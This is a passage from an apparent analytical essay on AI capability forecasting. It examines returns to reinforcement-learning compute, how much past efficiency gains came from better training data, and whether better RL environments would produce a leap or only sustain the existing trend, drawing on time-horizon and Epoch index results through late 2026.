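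A more important objection is that the slope can change. Epoch AI notes that an improved training recipe from Khatri and colleagues had more than twice the slope of GRPO on comparable benchmarks, though with far less compute than OpenAI used. Because the scale is logarithmic, if laboratories doubled the slope, a gain that used to take 10,000 times more RL training would take only 100 times more.

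Epoch AI thinks that better and more varied tasks have probably made models gain more from the same increase in RL training since o3, but it gives no direct measurement. The experiment by Zeng and colleagues in the previous section measured this effect in a small model, which gained roughly 20 times as much per GPU-hour from new environments as from more training on its old problems. That model had already stopped improving on its old problems, so the difference would be smaller for a model that was still improving.

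Ord's explanation for RL's poor returns is also incomplete. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, he points out that pretraining gives a model something to learn from at every token, whereas in RL a model may produce thousands or millions of tokens before it gets a score. But if RL were always 10,000 times less informative, a laboratory would need 10,000 times more compute to reach any given level, and each further tenfold increase would still bring the same gain as before, so the line would shift to the right without becoming flatter.

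The line would become flatter if attempts grew longer during training, as they did for R1-Zero. If their length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times more compute allows only 10 times more steps. That alone could make the line half as steep. A laboratory could reduce the effect by keeping attempts short.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes RL that rewards correct answers but penalises long thinking. On tests such as the AIME, the model first improved by thinking for longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and finally improved again by extending its answers. Meta also reports steady gains on tasks outside the training set, but plots them against training steps instead of compute, so they can't be compared directly with Ord's figures.

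Long thinking also becomes cheaper after a model comes out, partly because developers can distil it into smaller models. Epoch AI compared two OpenAI models on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to get roughly 27 per cent right, while in December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that costs generally fall five- to tenfold per year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later. The real fall may be smaller, because distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in practice.

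More RL lets models do some tasks that earlier models could not do with any amount of thinking. Epoch AI gives many of METR's tasks as examples. Ord's exchange rate between RL training and inference compute therefore doesn't apply to these tasks. But Epoch AI agrees with Ord that models often need long chains of reasoning and many actions to do these tasks, which makes each use expensive at first.

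### The S-shaped curve

Ord assumed that his straight lines were the middle of a longer S-shaped curve. Khatri and colleagues fitted such a curve to RL runs that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. It gives the pass rate *R* after an amount of compute *C*:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

*R₀* is the pass rate at the start, and *A* is the ceiling the model approaches with unlimited compute. *C_mid* is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is.

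A change in method can raise the ceiling or only help the model approach it sooner. In this invented example, a model starts at 20 per cent and *B* is 1. In the original run, the ceiling is 60 per cent and the model is halfway there after 1,000 GPU-hours. One change halves the time to the midpoint, and another raises the ceiling to 70 per cent:

| GPU-hours | Original run | Midpoint at 500 hours | Ceiling of 70% |
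|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40.0% | 46.7% | 45.0% |
| 10,000 | 56.4% | 58.1% | 65.5% |
| 100,000 | 59.6% | 59.8% | 69.5% |

The faster method looks best in a short run but has almost no advantage in a long one. A laboratory that chooses its methods based on short experiments may therefore pick the wrong one.

Khatri and colleagues found that these changes raised the ceiling:

- Using a larger model. A much larger one overtook the final score of a model with 8 billion parameters after a sixth of the RL compute.
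- Allowing answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000, which slowed progress at first. This fits Ord's argument that models need longer thinking to benefit from more RL.
- Training on more tasks at each step.
- Calculating the model's last layer with more precise numbers, which raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent in one comparison.
- Using a better formula for turning scores into updates.

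Other changes mainly affected training speed. The model reached nearly the same ceiling much sooner when it could start new attempts while its weights were still updating. Different ways of scaling the advantages made little difference. When the researchers combined the best choices and then reversed them one at a time, most versions ended close to the same ceiling, so no single choice explains the result.

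The curve, when fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run, accurately predicted the run's results up to 100,000 GPU-hours. The researchers combined existing methods, which supports the view that laboratories can get more from RL without a breakthrough.

But the formula applies only to a fixed model and a fixed set of tasks. The main experiments trained repeatedly on the same set of about 53,000 maths problems. A laboratory that adds new tasks or starts from a better model gets a new curve, possibly with a much higher ceiling. Laboratories can use the formula to judge when continuing a run would bring little further improvement, but not to settle whether Mechanize's thousands of environments would produce a leap.

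### Measurements from 2026

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how the starting model affects how much is gained from RL. The study used chess because small models can learn it and software can check every move. Models with up to 1 billion parameters were trained on human games and then with RL on chess puzzles. Each tenfold increase in RL compute added about the same number of points, as in Ord's charts, but models pretrained on more games gained more from each increase. A language model trained mostly on maths text showed the same pattern.

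This is another reason to doubt that the slope for o1 and o3 still holds. Better pretraining, including training on good synthetic text, could make each later unit of RL compute more productive. Shen and colleagues also found that the best share of compute to use for RL grew with the budget, from 5 to 32 per cent for a model with 20 million parameters. Even so, each further gain of the same size took ten times as much RL compute.

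It is hard to tell from a short RL run whether performance is near a ceiling. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two copies of a 14-billion-parameter model, one on 48,000 maths problems and the other on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both an S-curve and a straight line to the first 200 steps of each run, and the two fits were often almost identical. When they continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, the maths-only run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Predictions were reliable for maths but much less reliable for coding and planning. Since extrapolation can fail even when compute nearly doubles, it gives little indication of what a thousandfold increase would do.

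How performance is measured also affects whether it can be predicted from compute. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained small game-playing agents at Google DeepMind. They could predict performance at up to 100 times more compute when they rated agents by how often one outscored another, but not when they used the average game score. In one of the two games, the best model size did not always grow with compute. The researchers argue that there is no reason to expect scaling laws in every RL environment.

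The most useful experiments for judging Mechanize's forecast would hold compute fixed and vary the quality of the tasks. The closest ones so far vary only their difficulty:

- *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) compares mixtures of 5,000 problems for a model with 7 billion parameters. Training only on hard problems made the model much worse at easy ones. Adding easy problems largely prevented this and cost only a little on the hard ones, but adding very easy problems didn't help.
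- *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports that training on easy and medium problems worked better than training on the full set, which also contained hard ones.

These results suggest that a laboratory can get more from the same compute by choosing tasks better. Hard tasks may still be useful, because difficulty depends partly on how long the model is allowed to think. In the *MagicBeanStalk* experiment, the share of problems that counted as hard fell from 33.1 to 10.6 per cent when the token limit rose. Careful selection may bring little benefit in some cases. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) compares two ways of filtering tasks, one of which removed 5 per cent of the useful training signal and the other 27.6 per cent. The resulting models differed by less than one point, although the experiment was too small to show that they were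 equally good.

None of these experiments tests whether more realistic and varied environments raise the returns of a very large run, which is mainly what Mechanize had in mind. Frontier developers could test this by training the same model twice with equal compute, once on their old tasks and once on new ones. Their announcements are usually harder to interpret. *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2* (Willison, 2026) quotes Meta as saying that it greatly increased the compute for coding tasks and also made its environments more varied. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from each change.

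## How much past progress came from better data

Every year, developers need less computing power to train a model to a given level of ability. Forecasters usually call this algorithmic progress, a term that suggests a steady supply of new ideas about how to build and train models. If most of this progress came from better training data instead, AI has already improved for years with few new methods, and laboratories might be able to repeat this with synthetic data and training environments.

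### How quickly training has become more efficient

Researchers usually express the gain as a yearly multiplier. A multiplier of 3 means that reaching a given score takes a third of the compute it took a year earlier.

Estimates vary widely. A 2024 study listed by Epoch AI found a multiplier of about 3 between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 64. The main estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* is 6. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the model that has reached each level of ability with the least compute so far. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about 4 in 2025. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that his figure probably counts some gains twice, such as those from engineering work that only restores the efficiency a company lost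 when it moved to a larger cluster of chips.

The data behind these estimates is thin. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, was about as capable and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair would imply that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year. Epoch AI's Anson Ho, who worked on two of the studies, puts the true factor at around 10 a year, including gains from post-training, with an 80 per cent chance that it lies between 2 and 50.

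Even a tenfold yearly gain in training efficiency is hard to explain by algorithms alone. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the later model's training would be about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are fairly similar. Ho thinks the gain came from both better data and a few design changes that help more as training runs grow.

### Millidge's argument for data

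Beren Millidge argued in August 2025 that much of recent AI progress came from better data. He could think of few algorithmic changes in the previous three years that had a massive effect, and the main ones, RLVR and mid-training, both depend heavily on their datasets. He noted that Alibaba's Qwen3 performs far better than Meta's much older Llama 2 despite having almost the same architecture and training set-up, and he attributed nearly all of the difference to data. He also cited spending on data. The suppliers Scale AI and Surge AI each had revenue of around $1 billion, most of it apparently from large AI laboratories.

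For Millidge, better data is mostly data that resembles the tasks people care about, including benchmarks. He compared Qwen3 to a child drilled for an exam since birth, and Llama 2 to a child who wandered in from the jungle. Llama 2 would probably do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests models on those. On this view, some of the progress is real specialisation in useful work and some is preparation for benchmarks.

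He admitted that he was relying on experience in the field and had no detailed evidence. He suggested testing the idea by training old and new model designs on old and new datasets with the same compute, and he expected the datasets to make the bigger difference.

### Old and new models on old and new data

Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han published an experiment of this kind in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe and one public dataset. A recipe covers the architecture, the optimiser (the rule for adjusting the weights) and the training settings. The recipes run from GPT-2 to the Allen Institute's OLMo 2. The earliest dataset is OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest is Ultra-FineWeb, which a trained classifier picked from a far larger collection of web pages.

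The researchers trained models with five amounts of compute, from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. For each combination of recipe, dataset and compute budget, they looked for the best way to split the compute between a larger model and more training text. They compared models by their average scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. They could not compare them by how well they predicted text, because some datasets have text that is easier to predict.

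Plotting score against compute gives a curve for each recipe or dataset, and a compute multiplier is the horizontal distance between two curves. Suppose a model trained on the 2019 dataset scores 40 with 10¹⁹ FLOP, and a model trained on the 2025 dataset first reaches 40 with 8.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The multiplier is:

10¹⁹ ÷ (8.3 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 12

The scores in this example are invented, but 12 is the multiplier that Patel and Han found for data at their largest budget:

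| What changes from 2019 to 2025 | Multiplier over six years | Multiplier per year |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 12.0 | 1.51 |
| Model recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 |
| Both | about 15 | 1.57 |

The data multiplier is 3.24 times as large as the model multiplier. Patel and Han also trained all 49 combinations of recipe and dataset at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The sum of a fixed number of points for each recipe and each dataset explained 88 per cent of the variation in scores, so a better recipe didn't need a particular dataset to work.

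The savings in compute overlap, however. If they were independent, changing both the dataset and the recipe would give a 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44-fold, saving, but the yearly figure of 1.57 compounds to only 15. This is possibly because scores rise faster with compute when the data is good, so a few extra points from a better recipe take less extra compute to match. Data's share of the gain therefore depends on which change comes first. If the dataset changes first, it accounts for a factor of 12 and the recipe for only 1.25. If the recipe changes first, it accounts for a factor of 3.7 and the dataset for about 4. On a logarithmic scale, data's share is between half and nine-tenths.

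The cost of training nanochat, a small open-source model, also suggests that better data was important. Nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* roughly attributes a factor of 8 in this 600-fold saving to better data, 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning algorithms and 2.5 to fitting the software to the hardware. These factors are guesses, but a more direct test followed in March 2026, when a contributor cut nanochat's training time from 2.76 to 2.02 hours by changing the dataset.

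The choice of test affects all of these results. In Patel and Han's experiment, the Pile, a varied collection that includes patents, legal opinions and computer code, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. It might have done better on a test of legal or programming knowledge. So some of the 12-fold gain probably comes from the newer datasets more closely matching multiple-choice questions in English, as Millidge's comparison with exam preparation suggests.

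### Whether the result holds for large models

The largest run in the experiment used 10¹⁹ FLOP, while frontier pretraining runs use roughly 5 × 10²⁶, about 50 million times as much. By the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP trains a model with about 300 million parameters on about 6 billion tokens. OpenWebText, the smallest dataset, has 9 billion tokens, so it was probably large enough for every run, and the experiment captured little of the benefit of the newer datasets' size. A frontier model trained on OpenWebText would have to repeat it thousands of times. In this respect, the experiment understates how much data has contributed.

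It may also overstate the value of filtering. A small model has little capacity to spare for junk, while a large one can absorb it and still learn from the rest. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) tested this by comparing a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, with five filtered versions of it, the strictest of which kept only 2.1 per cent of the text. For a model with 15 million parameters, most of the filtered versions worked better than the unfiltered text. Models with 330 million parameters or more did best with the unfiltered text if they trained on it for long enough. Larger models even benefited from extra documents whose words were in random order.

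Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all of Common Crawl would start to work better than training on one standard filtered version at about 10³⁰ FLOP, roughly 2,000 times the compute of current frontier runs. This is a long extrapolation from samples of at most 10 billion tokens. If the estimate is roughly right, filtering still helps today's largest models, but less than it helps small ones.

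There are already signs of this at modest scale. *Ultra-FineWeb* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the newest dataset in the experiment, compares a broad web dataset called FineWeb with a subset chosen for educational value. After 8 billion tokens of training, the model trained on the subset scored higher on HellaSwag, a common-sense test. After 380 billion, the model trained on the broad dataset scored higher on HellaSwag and other tests.

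The experiment also leaves out much of what model research has achieved. Patel and Han compare models trained with the same small number of arithmetic operations, so they give little credit to the many changes since 2019 that made larger runs possible, for example by keeping training stable for months or fitting longer documents into memory. A developer using only 2019 methods might not have been able to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP at all, however good the dataset.

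Finally, most of the datasets are selected from the same stock of web pages. Laboratories can keep improving the selection, but each improvement leaves less to gain. Known methods can get somewhat more out of the same pages. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) matched its baseline with about a fifth of the text by combining repeated passes over the text, stronger protection against memorising it, larger models and groups of models working together. However, the experiments used only 200 million tokens.

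### Design changes that help more at scale

A study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology seems at first to contradict Patel and Han. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain the 2024 estimate that Epoch AI lists, which implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They could account for 3,360 of it, and two changes supplied 88 per cent of that on a logarithmic scale:

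- Developers replaced the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time, with the transformer. This gave a 352-fold gain at 2023 levels of compute.
- They changed how they divided compute between model size and data. Advice from 2020 favoured large models trained on relatively little text. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that the two should grow together, which gave another 3.7-fold gain.

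Everything else they counted gave a 2.6-fold gain. When they reversed four later improvements to the transformer at once, efficiency fell by a factor of only 1.33.

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. It was about 8-fold for the weaker models in the experiments and 29-fold for stronger ones. Extrapolation gives about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels, and more after that. A company that only trained larger transformers every year would therefore seem to be making algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its efficiency would rise by about 63 per cent a year if measured against LSTMs, but not at all if measured against ordinary transformers.

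This is good evidence that forecasters have mistaken the growing benefit of one old idea for a series of new ones, but it is weak evidence about the effect of better data. Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same dataset, C4, and scored each by how well it predicted text from C4. They took a rough estimate of the gain from data, up to 3-fold, from other research, but considered it too uncertain to include in their total.

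Their score might not reflect all the benefit of better data. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), by researchers at Apple and Oxford, reports that selecting web pages with a classifier raises benchmark scores without necessarily making a model better at predicting high-quality text.

The study leaves a factor of about 6.5 unexplained, but its total is too uncertain to credit that remainder to better data. The first version of the study put the total at 6,930, about twice the later figure. The experiments used tiny models, and the results for 2023 come from extending the curves to far more compute. Changing the gap between the slopes of the two curves by 25 per cent in either direction gives totals from 485 to 35,860, even when the curves still match the experiments at 10¹⁶ FLOP.

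The two studies agree more closely than their headline results suggest. Patel and Han's comparison starts in 2019, after the transformer was introduced, so it doesn't include the switch to the transformer. Apart from the change in how developers divided compute, both studies find fairly modest gains from later changes to the model, 3.7-fold in one and 2.6-fold in the other.

These gains may be larger at the frontier. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 2-fold gain to mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites research that found 7-fold and 20-fold gains at larger scales. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply to an earlier version of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, lists many innovations that the study didn't test, including an optimiser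 called Muon that may double efficiency by itself. Members of the team replied that the study covered only the period up to 2023.

The same exchange shows that the question is hard to settle by comparing finished models. DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher matched two 2023 model families on HellaSwag with about a tenth of the compute. The critic took this as evidence of a better training method, but Gopher's training set contained about 20 times as much text from books, which could also explain the result.

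### Whether the precedent covers synthetic data

There is fairly strong precedent for progress from better selection of human text. In small models, better selection improved efficiency more than six years of changes to the model did. The gain was steady rather than sudden, multiplying efficiency by 1.51 a year.

Language models already helped to improve training data. To build Ultra-FineWeb, Wang, Fu and their colleagues trained a classifier on examples of good text. They tested candidate examples by adding them to the last stage of a nearly finished model's training and checking whether its scores rose. Each test took about 110 GPU-hours, compared with 1,200 for training a model from scratch. The examples they chose included web pages that a language model had rated highly and educational text that a model had written, but the dataset itself consists of existing web pages that the classifier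 selected.

This method resembles how developers now build environments, since both produce many candidates and keep those that pass a check. It also had a limit that matters for the stronger forecasts. When the team retrained the classifier on its own selections, only the first round helped, and some later rounds made the resulting models worse.

The historical evidence for synthetic data is weaker because it comes mostly from finished models that differ in many ways. Epoch AI gives DistilBERT as an early example of distillation, which kept 97 per cent of a larger model's abilities with 3 per cent of the compute, not counting what the larger model had used. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the cost of running a model at a given level of ability falls about threefold each year, excluding the effects of falling hardware prices and competition. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*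 attributes this fall mainly to distillation. Neither figure measures how much synthetic data has raised the abilities of the best models.

We have hardly any long-run record for environments. Ho notes that models improved a good deal in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data explains this more easily than design changes that depend on scale. DeepSeek's report that better synthetic data and environments produced nearly all of its post-training gains in 2026 is consistent with that explanation. But no public experiment has trained the same model on environments from successive years, as Patel and Han did with web text.

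The precedent therefore supports the idea that known methods can achieve a lot with better training material. It doesn't show how much synthetic data or generated environments will add. They could keep improving after the best web pages run out, because models can produce more of them, but they also require graders and sources of new material, which selecting human text did not require.

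## Whether the gains are already part of the trend

Better web text made training more efficient for six years without causing a sudden leap. People who expect a leap from RL environments argue that this time is different because laboratories' first environments were so poor.

### The argument for a jump

After OpenAI's o1 showed in September 2024 that RL on checkable problems worked, companies rushed to do more of it. They could add compute quickly, but good tasks took much longer to make, so they trained on maths questions, programming contests and buggy copies of websites. Models still improved a lot. On this view, companies have scaled up the compute but not the quality of the environments, and a large delayed gain will arrive all at once when they do as much training on good ones.

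The timing is plausible too. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Anthropic arguably took about a year and a half to match OpenAI's chatbots, and Google took more than two years. If laboratories need a similar amount of time to learn to do RL well, the full benefit of o1's method would arrive in 2026 or 2027.

### Greenblatt's reply

Ryan Greenblatt answered in September 2025 that steady trends are the combined result of advances like this one, and that progress would have slowed without them. In his view, each advance seems to people inside a company big enough to push progress above the trend. He thought better environments had already driven a substantial part of the progress since late 2024, so extrapolating that progress already assumes that environments will keep improving.

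Suppose a company's models gain 14 points a year on some index, with 5 coming from larger pretraining runs, 3 from more RL compute, 4 from better environments and 2 from everything else. The next year, environments contribute 6 points, but RL compute contributes only 1 because its easy gains have run out. The index still rises by 14 points. Progress would exceed the trend only if the gains from environments grew by more than the gains from other sources shrank.

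One objection Greenblatt considered is that companies neglected environments until recently, so the past trend includes little of their benefit. He replied that the effort now going into environments is taken from other work that was nearly as useful, and that companies have always shifted effort in this way. He accepted that building good environments might be a much better use of resources than anything else, but thought public evidence provided little support for such a specific claim.

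Another objection is that AI will soon cross a threshold and build good environments by itself. Greenblatt expected models to help people build mediocre ones long before that, which would spread the benefit over years. He guessed that an engineer needs a few days to build a good new class of environments, so a model would need a time horizon of at least 24 hours at an 80 per cent success rate to do the same. He thought that was perhaps three years away.

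That now looks too slow. The 80 per cent horizon reached 3 hours in April 2026 (Todd, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). If it doubles every four months, it will reach 24 hours around April 2027. Greenblatt was right about the gradual start, however, since DeepSeek's models were already building tasks for their own training in 2025. Some evidence also suggests that the hardest part of the job remains. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Designing an evaluation is much like designing an environment, because both need a worthwhile task and a reliable way to score it.

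Greenblatt also considered whether companies were botching their largest training runs and would leap ahead once they got them right. He thought they would always botch them to some extent, because by the time they learn to train at one scale, they are moving to a larger one. The last objection concerned a rumoured advance in checking answers, which OpenAI had used to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He guessed that it was worth less than three months of progress in software engineering, and noted that Google DeepMind had done about as well, probably without it.

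A weakness of his reply is its resemblance to the argument that nobody can beat the stock market because prices already reflect everything known. Markets are efficient when many people can act quickly on what they know, but AI companies are short of researchers and of the compute to test ideas, so they could leave a large gain unused for a year or two. The trend was also only about two years old when he wrote.

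But the forecast of a leap from RL had already failed once. Early in 2025, Greenblatt himself found the case for very fast progress that year reasonably compelling. Such progress could have meant a 50 per cent time horizon of 8 hours by August, he writes in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of a little over two hours. Companies had greatly scaled up RL, and the horizon was doubling about 50 per cent faster than its historical rate, but it had not made a very large jump.

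### How many months a gain is worth

Greenblatt's answer about botched runs includes a useful yardstick. He reckoned that a fourfold gain in effective compute is worth only about half a year of progress, and he doubted that fixing the runs could bring more than that, since a company could always train at a quarter of the scale until it had solved its problems. If every fourfold gain is worth six months, then:

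months of progress = 6 × ln(gain) ÷ ln(4)

| Gain in effective compute | Progress at the usual rate |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 months |
| 4 times | 6 months |
| 10 times | 10 months |
| 16 times | 12 months |
| 100 times | 20 months |

So an extraordinary discovery that made training ten times as efficient overnight would put a company ten months ahead of schedule. The twelvefold saving that Patel and Han measured from six years of better web datasets would put it about eleven months ahead.

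Better environments would have to do even more, because they improve only the RL stage. By Toby Ord's rough exchange rates, a millionfold increase in RL compute brings about the same gain as a hundredfold increase in pretraining. That makes an improvement in RL worth only its cube root in pretraining:

| Gain in the productivity of RL | Equivalent gain in pretraining | Progress at the usual rate |
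|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.2 times | 3 months |
| 20 times | 2.7 times | 4 months |
| 1,000 times | 10 times | 10 months |

The small model that Zeng and colleagues moved to new environments gained roughly 20 times as much per GPU-hour as it had on its old problems. A frontier laboratory that achieved the same across all its RL would be about four months ahead. However, Ord's rates come from OpenAI's early tasks, and people who expect a jump think better tasks would change those rates.

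The yardstick is also uncertain. It implies that effective compute grows 16-fold a year, which would be the case if training compute and efficiency each grew fourfold. Anson Ho's central estimate for efficiency is tenfold, which would make the total 40-fold. At that faster rate, a tenfold gain would be worth seven and a half months of progress instead of ten.

### What time horizons show

Time horizons have grown faster since Greenblatt's reply, but they have also become harder to measure. He put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. In January 2026, METR changed its tasks and testing software. According to *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, this cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, which made growth over the same period look about a quarter faster.

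Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who works at METR, predicted on 14 January that the longest 50 per cent horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. Within weeks, she wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that her forecast felt much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours. She now guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

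Going from 5 to 12 hours in that time means the horizon doubled every two months. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the bottom of that range, the horizon had barely grown since Opus 4.5, and at the top it had doubled every three weeks. METR had only 19 tasks that would take a person more than 8 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once. A jump could have happened in early 2026 without showing up clearly on METR's chart, the best known in the field.

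Horizons could also rise sharply without any jump in ability. Cotra points out that few projects are a year long in the way that fixing one bug is an hour long, because a large project usually breaks down into pieces that take days or weeks. A model that can reliably do two-week tasks and keep good notes might therefore complete some projects of almost any length. In that case, a small improvement in ability would turn a horizon of weeks into one of years.

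The scale is also uneven at the short end. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking a person 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may exaggerate progress in earlier years, but it can't explain the fast growth since GPT-5, whose time horizon was already above 30 minutes.

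In November, METR published a new set of tests with much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

### What the Epoch index shows

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers more subjects and shows the trend more clearly. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) that the index rose at a roughly constant rate from 2022 to 2024, then two to three times as fast once reasoning models arrived in September 2024. Epoch AI put the faster rate at about 14 points a year.

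This shows that known methods can push progress above trend, because RL and longer thinking did so. They made the slope steeper rather than causing a single leap. In the 26 months to November 2026, the new rate would add about 30 points, compared with 10 to 15 at the old rate. The difference equals more than a year of progress even at the new rate.

Whether gains are "already in the trend" depends on which trend is meant. Most of what RL has achieved would surprise someone who extrapolated from 2022 to 2024 but seem normal to someone who started from 2025. Greenblatt's argument is about the trend starting in 2025, and he agreed that RL had probably caused somewhat above-trend progress that year.

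On 9 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, beating the previous record of 169, set by GPT-6 Astra. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that this is above even the faster trend, though they caution that it is one data point. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched that score later that month. In January, Cotra had forecast 169 for the end of the year.

At 14 points a year, five points is about four months of progress, or a 2.7-fold gain in effective compute by Greenblatt's measure. That is notable but small compared with the leap some people expected. The scores are also imprecise. Bogaart and colleagues put the chance that GPT-6 Astra was more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 at only 72 per cent, so a gap of a point or two is weak evidence of a real difference between models.

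### Greenblatt's second forecast

Greenblatt had expected progress in 2026 to be slightly slower than in 2025, partly because he thought companies had already made the easiest gains in RL. By April 2026, he expected it to be a good deal faster. In his update for Redwood Research, he nearly doubled his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, from around 15 per cent to a little under 30.

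His largest error was about easily checked software tasks that need few new ideas. He expected models' time horizon on these tasks to be 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but it seemed to be about 20 times as long, and possibly more than 100. A factor of five is 2.3 doublings, or about eight months of progress at the 2025 rate.

In September 2025, he had extrapolated that models would complete half of all month-long, easily checked tasks within three years. By March 2026, he tentatively thought that the best public models' horizon on his narrower class of tasks was already between a month and several years, if they had good software around them and a budget similar to a person's pay. But he expected the horizon at a 90 per cent success rate to be only hours or days even at the end of 2026.

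He gave four main reasons for the change:

- **Better models than expected.** Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 both beat his expectations, and then Opus 4.6 did so again.
- **Very large projects.** He had seen models do work that would take people months or years. One example was a C compiler (a program that turns code into something a computer can run), which Claude wrote almost entirely by itself.
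- **Larger training runs.** He expected companies to use much more training compute in 2026, probably mostly for pretraining, and to get large returns from it.
- **Better scaffolding.** Scaffolding is the software around a model that gives it tools, divides up its work and tells it to continue. He thought fairly simple improvements would make existing models much more useful on large tasks.

None of the four is a breakthrough in environments, although the results raised his opinion of RL. Part of the 20-fold gap comes from models testing their own work as they go, which needs no new environment, so the gap doesn't measure RL's contribution alone.

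Greenblatt was therefore wrong about how fast models would improve in 2026, but the events don't clearly contradict his view of the cause. In his new forecast, he still didn't expect AI to take over research soon. He gave early 2031 as his median date for a slightly weaker milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would lose less by dismissing all its researchers than by going back to the AI of 2020.

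### How other forecasters did

Most forecasters made the same mistake as Greenblatt. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. Experts did better but were still too slow. These are some of the results that Todd gives, including his own forecasts:

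| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (contest programming), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| The same | 6 hours (Todd) | On course in October 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
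| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. A December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026.

Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that a reader who expected their six-month predictions to take 6 to 18 months would have done well. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI progress speeds up dramatically, was also slightly too fast. Events have moved 70 to 90 per cent as quickly as it described.

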